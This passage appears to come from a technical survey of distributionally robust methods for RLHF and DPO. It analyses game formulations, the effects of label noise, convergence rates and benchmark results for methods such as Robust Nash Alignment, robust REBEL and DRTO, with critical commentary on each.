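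The order of play matters when the adversary chooses both the rival policy and the preference function. Suppose two responses A and B look equally good, and ρ = 0.02 lets the probability that A beats B vary between 40% and 60%. A policy that commits first does best by giving each response half the time. The adversary can then choose a rival that always answers A and raise A's chance of beating B to 60%, which leaves the policy with a win rate of 45%. If the adversary has to commit to one rival and one preference function first, the policy can copy the rival and win 50% of the time. Because the two values differ, simultaneous play has no equilibrium in which the adversary uses a single rival and preference function. With known preferences, both values would be 50%.

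The minimax theorem does not apply here because the win rate multiplies the rival's probabilities by the preference probabilities, which makes it non-convex in the two together. The worst case is also hard to compute, even for a fixed policy. Ahmed and colleagues therefore attach a multiplier γ to the adversary's budget, as in the dual problem for Wasserstein balls, and treat γ as a fourth player. The policy and γ maximise, while the rival and the preference function minimise.

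The solution of this substitute game never overstates the policy's worst-case value on the slightly restricted set of preferences that the algorithm uses, but it may understate that value by up to ρ times the smallest allowed γ. The convergence proof requires this γ to be at least 1/(4τ), where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. With τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, values from Ahmed and colleagues' tabular experiment, the bound allows an error of 1, the entire range of a win rate. An additional condition removes this error, but Ahmed and colleagues say that their experiments do not verify any guarantee.

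The tabular experiment has 60 prompts, each with three responses whose preferences form a cycle with one narrow margin and two wide ones. Training at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 raised the worst-case value at the same radius on all 60 prompts, by 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049 on average. A policy trained at 0.4 did worse than Nash learning when the actual radius was 0.1 or less. The wide margins are 25 to 40 percentage points. Closing a 25-point margin takes a radius of only 0.14, so an adversary with a radius of 0.2 can close some of them, although the paper describes them as out of the adversary's reach.

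They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, with PairRM as the preference function. Three language models not used in training compared its summaries with those of a Nash-trained model. The robust policy won 57.7% to 73.2% of comparisons in five of the six combinations of judge and radius, and 49.2% in the sixth. No radius was best for every judge. The experiment tested distribution shift by using judges with different preferences, but it did not test corrupted labels.

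### What wrong labels do to these games

Random label errors do limited harm to the games between policies. Reversing a share η of the labels multiplies every preference probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2η. With 20% reversals, the 65%, 75% and 60% of the cyclic example become 59%, 65% and 56%. Without KL penalties, the Nash policy and the SLHF leader's answer stay the same, because they depend only on the relative sizes of these distances. With KL penalties, 20% reversals have the same effect as multiplying τ by 1.67, which keeps the policies closer to their references. This holds only if the errors are random and there are enough comparisons to estimate the probabilities well. Neither game corrects systematic errors.

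The games between a policy and a reward model do not correct wrong labels either, because they take the labels as true and correct only the reward model's departures from them. The search for evaluator errors can find some effects of noise, because the predictions of five models trained on different noisy data will differ more. But if annotators share a bias, all five models will learn it and give the same wrong answer.

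Robust Nash Alignment is the only one of these methods whose adversary can change the preferences, so it's the only one that addresses label noise directly. However, the radius that limits those changes is small for that purpose. If 20% reversals have turned a 90% preference into 74%, restoring it takes a radius of 0.08, and all pairs of responses to a prompt share one radius. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so covering this error on every pair would take a radius of about 2.3. In their experiment with eight responses per prompt, Ahmed and colleagues trained with radii of at most 0.15, which is enough for one such pair.

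## Robust objectives when the model generates its own training responses

Many developers let the policy write new responses throughout training, score them with a reward model, and update the policy on the scores. SSAPO's policy also wrote its own responses, but it ranked them itself. With a reward model, each round of training has its own data distribution. Sahu and Wells write the probability of a training example in round t as

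P(x) · π_t(y1 | x) · π_t(y2 | x) · P(Δr | x, y1, y2),

where π_t is the current policy and Δr is the observed difference between the rewards of the two responses. An ambiguity set around this distribution moves whenever the policy does. An adversary that can only reweight a batch now reweights responses the policy already tends to write, so it cannot bring back a kind of response that the policy has stopped producing.

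There are also no labels to reverse, but annotators' errors still reach the policy through the reward model, which averages out some random mistakes but turns systematic ones into a consistent bias in the scores. The regret method of Wang, Liu and Blanchet, described earlier, lets the adversary change the rewards. The algorithms below take the scores as given and instead reweight prompts, pairs or parts of responses, or shift the text embeddings.

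### Total variation in both stages of RLHF

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, make both stages of RLHF robust with total variation balls of radius ρ. When they fit the reward model, the adversary may change the distribution of preference pairs. When they train the policy, it may change only the distribution of prompts:

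max over π of min over Q with TV(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ of E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))], with x drawn from Q and y from π.

As before, a total variation adversary moves a share ρ of the weight from the lowest-loss examples to the highest-loss one. In the earlier example of four pairs, one mislabelled, ρ = 0.25 drops the easiest pair and doubles the weight of the mislabelled one. With 16 pairs and ρ = 0.2, the highest-loss pair gets 26% of the weight. The reward stage, like KLDPO, is therefore vulnerable to wrong labels.

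In the policy stage, the weight goes to the prompt whose response has the lowest reward after the KL penalty. The weights matter only because one set of parameters has to serve all prompts. If the policy could choose a separate distribution of responses for every prompt, the best distribution for a prompt would not depend on its weight. The weights also favour prompts on which every response scores badly, where there may be nothing to improve.

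For linear reward models, Mandal and colleagues prove that training gets within ε of the lowest robust loss after about 1/ε² steps with about 1/ε² pairs in each batch. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The batches have to grow because a small batch rarely contains the population's hardest examples, so it tends to underestimate the robust loss, and more steps do not remove this bias. The same rates hold for a robust version of DPO with log-linear policies.

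The theorem for the policy stage needs only about log(1/ε) steps, but batches of order 1/ε⁴. It assumes that the adversary leaves every prompt in the batch at least some fixed weight. The total variation adversary in the paper's algorithm breaks this assumption once ρ reaches 1/n, where n is the batch size, because it then takes all the weight from the best prompt. At ρ = 0.1, this happens in any batch of ten or more prompts, so the theorem doesn't cover this adversary at the large batch sizes it requires. The experiments also use PPO instead of the natural policy gradient method that the theorem applies to.

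Mandal and colleagues trained on Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets, and tested on held-out pairs from it and on two other benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. A policy's ranking appears to count as correct when it gives the preferred response the higher probability, which is the rule the paper states for another benchmark.

| Model and method | Unified-Feedback (no shift) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
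|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model, ordinary | 76.5 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Gemma-2B reward model, ρ = 0.2 | 76.4 | 82.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-2B, PPO | 59.8 | 66.9 | 59.9 |
| Gemma-2B, robust PPO, ρ = 0.1 | 59.8 | 68.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-2B, robust DPO, ρ = 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B, robust DPO, ρ = 0.4 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 |

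Robust DPO, which uses fixed pairs, shows the clearest gains, with 4 to 5 points under shift and 2 without on Mistral-7B. Robust PPO gains 1 to 2 points under shift at the best of six radii and loses nothing without shift, but at the other five radii it scores slightly below ordinary PPO on MT-Bench. The reward model barely changes. Differences of this size are also hard to separate from chance, because two ordinary reward models that the paper lists for the same filtered training data differ by 1.2, 1.4 and 2.2 points on the three tests.

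Mandal and colleagues emphasise reasoning, where the results are less stable than they first appear. On RewardBench, a test for reward models, robust training with radius ρ = 0.2 raises the Gemma model's average over five runs from 72.3% to 72.9%. Its reasoning score rises by 4.6 points, while its score on difficult chat questions falls by 2.5. At ρ = 0.4 the average falls to 61.0%. The largest reported gain, 23.4 points on mathematics, comes from a single run at ρ = 0.4. Over five runs at that radius, reasoning averaged 52.1%, compared with 66.8% for the ordinary model. With Mistral-7B, the ordinary reward model has a higher average than the robust one at every radius.

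Robust PPO raises the policy's reasoning score from 45.9% to 55.9%. The entire gain comes from mathematics, where the score rises from 14.1% to 38.3%, while the scores on all six programming tests fall.

### Robust regression to relative reward

Sahu and Wells start from REBEL, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a regression. The policy writes two responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training minimises (ξ_t − Δr)², where

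ξ_t = (1/s) [log(π(y1 | x) / π_t(y1 | x)) − log(π(y2 | x) / π_t(y2 | x))]

and s is a step size. This is DPO's margin with the previous round's policy as the reference and 1/s in place of β. DPO's loss only records which response won, whereas this one also aims for the right size of the difference.

For a Wasserstein ball of order 2, the inner maximisation becomes WDPO's gradient-norm penalty on the embeddings. The adversary can affect which policy is chosen because it can change the text. If it could change only the observed rewards, the worst-case loss would be exactly (√L + ε)², where L is the average loss. The policy with the lowest L would then also have the lowest worst-case loss, so the adversary would not affect the choice of policy, just as in the SGPO game on an unbounded line.

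For a KL ball, each pair again gets a weight proportional to e^(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is its loss, but the weights behave differently than in KLDPO because the policy equals π_t at the start of every round. At that point ξ_t is zero and the loss is the squared reward difference, so the adversary gives the most weight to the pairs with the largest differences in reward. If four pairs have reward differences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5, the last pair supplies 71% of the total pull on the policy in REBEL and 96% in the KL version at τ = 1. If the reward model has badly overrated one response, that response dominates the update.

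For a chi-squared ball, pairs with a loss below some threshold c get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to ℓ − c. A search over one number finds c. Sahu and Wells print the worst-case loss as the minimum over c of

c + √(2ρ · average of max(ℓ − c, 0)²).

This formula has an error. If every pair has a loss of 1, reweighting cannot change the average, yet for any ρ below one half the expression falls without limit as c decreases. With the divergence used in the paper's proof, the factor under the root should be 1 + 2ρ. The paper's implementation searches a finite list of candidates for c, so for ρ below one half it would always pick the lowest one. The radius ρ would then only scale the update, without affecting which pairs contribute to it.

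The n^(−1/2) rate holds in every round for the Wasserstein and KL balls, compared with the offline n^(−1/4) rate of Xu and colleagues and of Jian and Yang. For log-linear policies, the squared error in the parameters is of order d/n, where d is the number of parameters. The offline proofs bound the loss, which introduces a square root into the rate. For the Wasserstein ball, Sahu and Wells avoid this by bounding the gradient at the robust optimum instead. By duality, a single multiplier represents the adversary's choice, so they need to control the gradient over only a one-dimensional range. They only conjecture the n^(−1/2) rate for the chi-squared ball, which did best in their experiments.

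The conditions are harder to meet than offline because the coverage assumption on the feature differences must hold in every round, and training makes the policy more certain. Once the policy gives one response 99% probability, two draws are identical at least 98% of the time, and identical pairs carry no information. The KL result also assumes some random noise in the rewards, but a fixed reward model always gives the same response the same score.

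The faster rate also matters less here, because generating more responses takes compute but no new annotation. The theorems also assume that reward errors average to zero, and drawing more samples does not correct a biased reward model.

Sahu and Wells repeated the earlier emotion experiment, in which the reward shifts from mostly fear to anger. REBEL did well on the training mixture but, like DPO, got steadily worse as the reward shifted. The chi-squared version of REBEL had the most stable reward. The comparison somewhat favours the REBEL methods because they were trained on the actual reward differences, while the DPO methods were trained on one randomly sampled preference label per pair.

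The second test is the HH-RLHF comparison described earlier. REBEL without an adversary beat WDPO, and the robust versions of REBEL did even better.

| Method | Positive margins, 1B model (%) | Positive margins, 8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL, no adversary | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| REBEL, KL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3 | 78.0 |

The adversaries add 1.9 to 3.5 points, each with a stated uncertainty of 1.1 to 1.5. Since the baseline is REBEL itself, this is better evidence for robustness than a comparison with DPO. Sahu and Wells say their methods preserve performance on the training distribution, but this table covers only the shifted data. The test also scores text that other models wrote, not the policy's own answers.

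### Reweighting parts of a response

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) lets the adversary act inside the response. Its method, DRTO, builds on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), a form of PPO with a reward for every token. Most of that reward comes from a model trained with DPO, and this part is higher when the DPO model assigns the token a higher probability than the reference policy does.

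DRTO cuts each response into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens, at points where the policy gave the chosen token a probability below 5%. Such tokens often mark the start of a new step in an argument. A span's loss is the average PPO loss of its tokens. Each response starts with the same total weight, split evenly among its spans. The adversary then reweights the spans of 256 responses within a KL ball of radius 0.01 or a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1. Unlike KLDPO, the KL version of DRTO fixes the radius and solves for the temperature in every batch.

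At the start of an update, a token's PPO loss is the negative of its advantage, which estimates how much better the token was than the policy's usual choice. High-loss spans are therefore the ones that turned out worse than expected. If half the spans have an average advantage of 1 and the other half have −1, the KL adversary gives the worse half 57% of the weight and the chi-squared adversary gives it 66%. DRTO therefore learns more from bad spans than from good ones.

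The chi-squared version does not compute these weights directly. It minimises

average span loss + √ρ · standard deviation of the span losses,

which is an upper bound on the worst case. The bound is exact unless it implies negative weights. At ρ = 0.1, a span whose loss is more than 3.2 standard deviations below the average gets a negative weight, and the update makes this unusually good span less likely.

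Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems and Qwen3-8B on 5,000 programming prompts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | What differs from training | RTO | KL-DRTO | Chi-squared DRTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | little (school mathematics) | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K, step-by-step prompt | prompt format | 74.4 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | language | 66.0 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
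| MATH-500 | difficulty | 18.0 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| GPQA | topic and difficulty | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| HumanEval | programming tasks | 87.8 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| MBPP | programming tasks | 60.6 | 70.2 | 69.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | harder programming tasks | 37.8 | 40.5 | 40.0 |

In mathematics, the largest gain is on GSM8K, the test closest to the training data. A robust method should show the opposite pattern, with larger gains further from the training data. On the test that changes the language, the gains are 0.8 and 1.6 points. The scores on that test are all multiples of 0.4, which suggests a set of 250 problems, so these gains would amount to two and four problems.

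Both DRTO versions also used a smaller KL coefficient than RTO (0.005 instead of 0.01) and more new responses per round (512 instead of 256). A smaller coefficient lets the policy move further from the reference, which may account for part of the gain. Jin and colleagues trained each configuration once.

RTO is a weak baseline on the programming tests. The supervised model scored 69.4% on MBPP, so the DRTO variants' gains of 8 to 10 points over RTO there mostly recover what RTO had lost. On LiveCodeBench, KL-DRTO matches the supervised model's 40.5% and chi-squared DRTO falls just short of it. On HumanEval, both variants beat the supervised model's 84.8%, but KL-DRTO scores 2.4 points below RTO.

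DRTO loses little accuracy when there is no distribution shift. When Jin and colleagues trained on GSM8K's training problems and tested on its test problems, RTO scored 80.2%, KL-DRTO 80.1% and chi-squared DRTO 79.8%. Training with DRTO took 16% to 17% longer than with RTO.

Cutting responses into spans matters mainly for the chi-squared version. When its adversary reweighted whole responses, the score fell from 78.7% to 77.7% on GSM8K and from 22.4% to 18.6% on MATH-500. The KL version's scores changed by at most half a point. Adding the span adversary to plain PPO, without RTO's token rewards, raised the GSM8K score from 73.2% to about 77%. But it lowered the score on MATH-500, the harder test, from 17.0% to 15.8% with the KL ball and 14.2% with the chi-squared ball.
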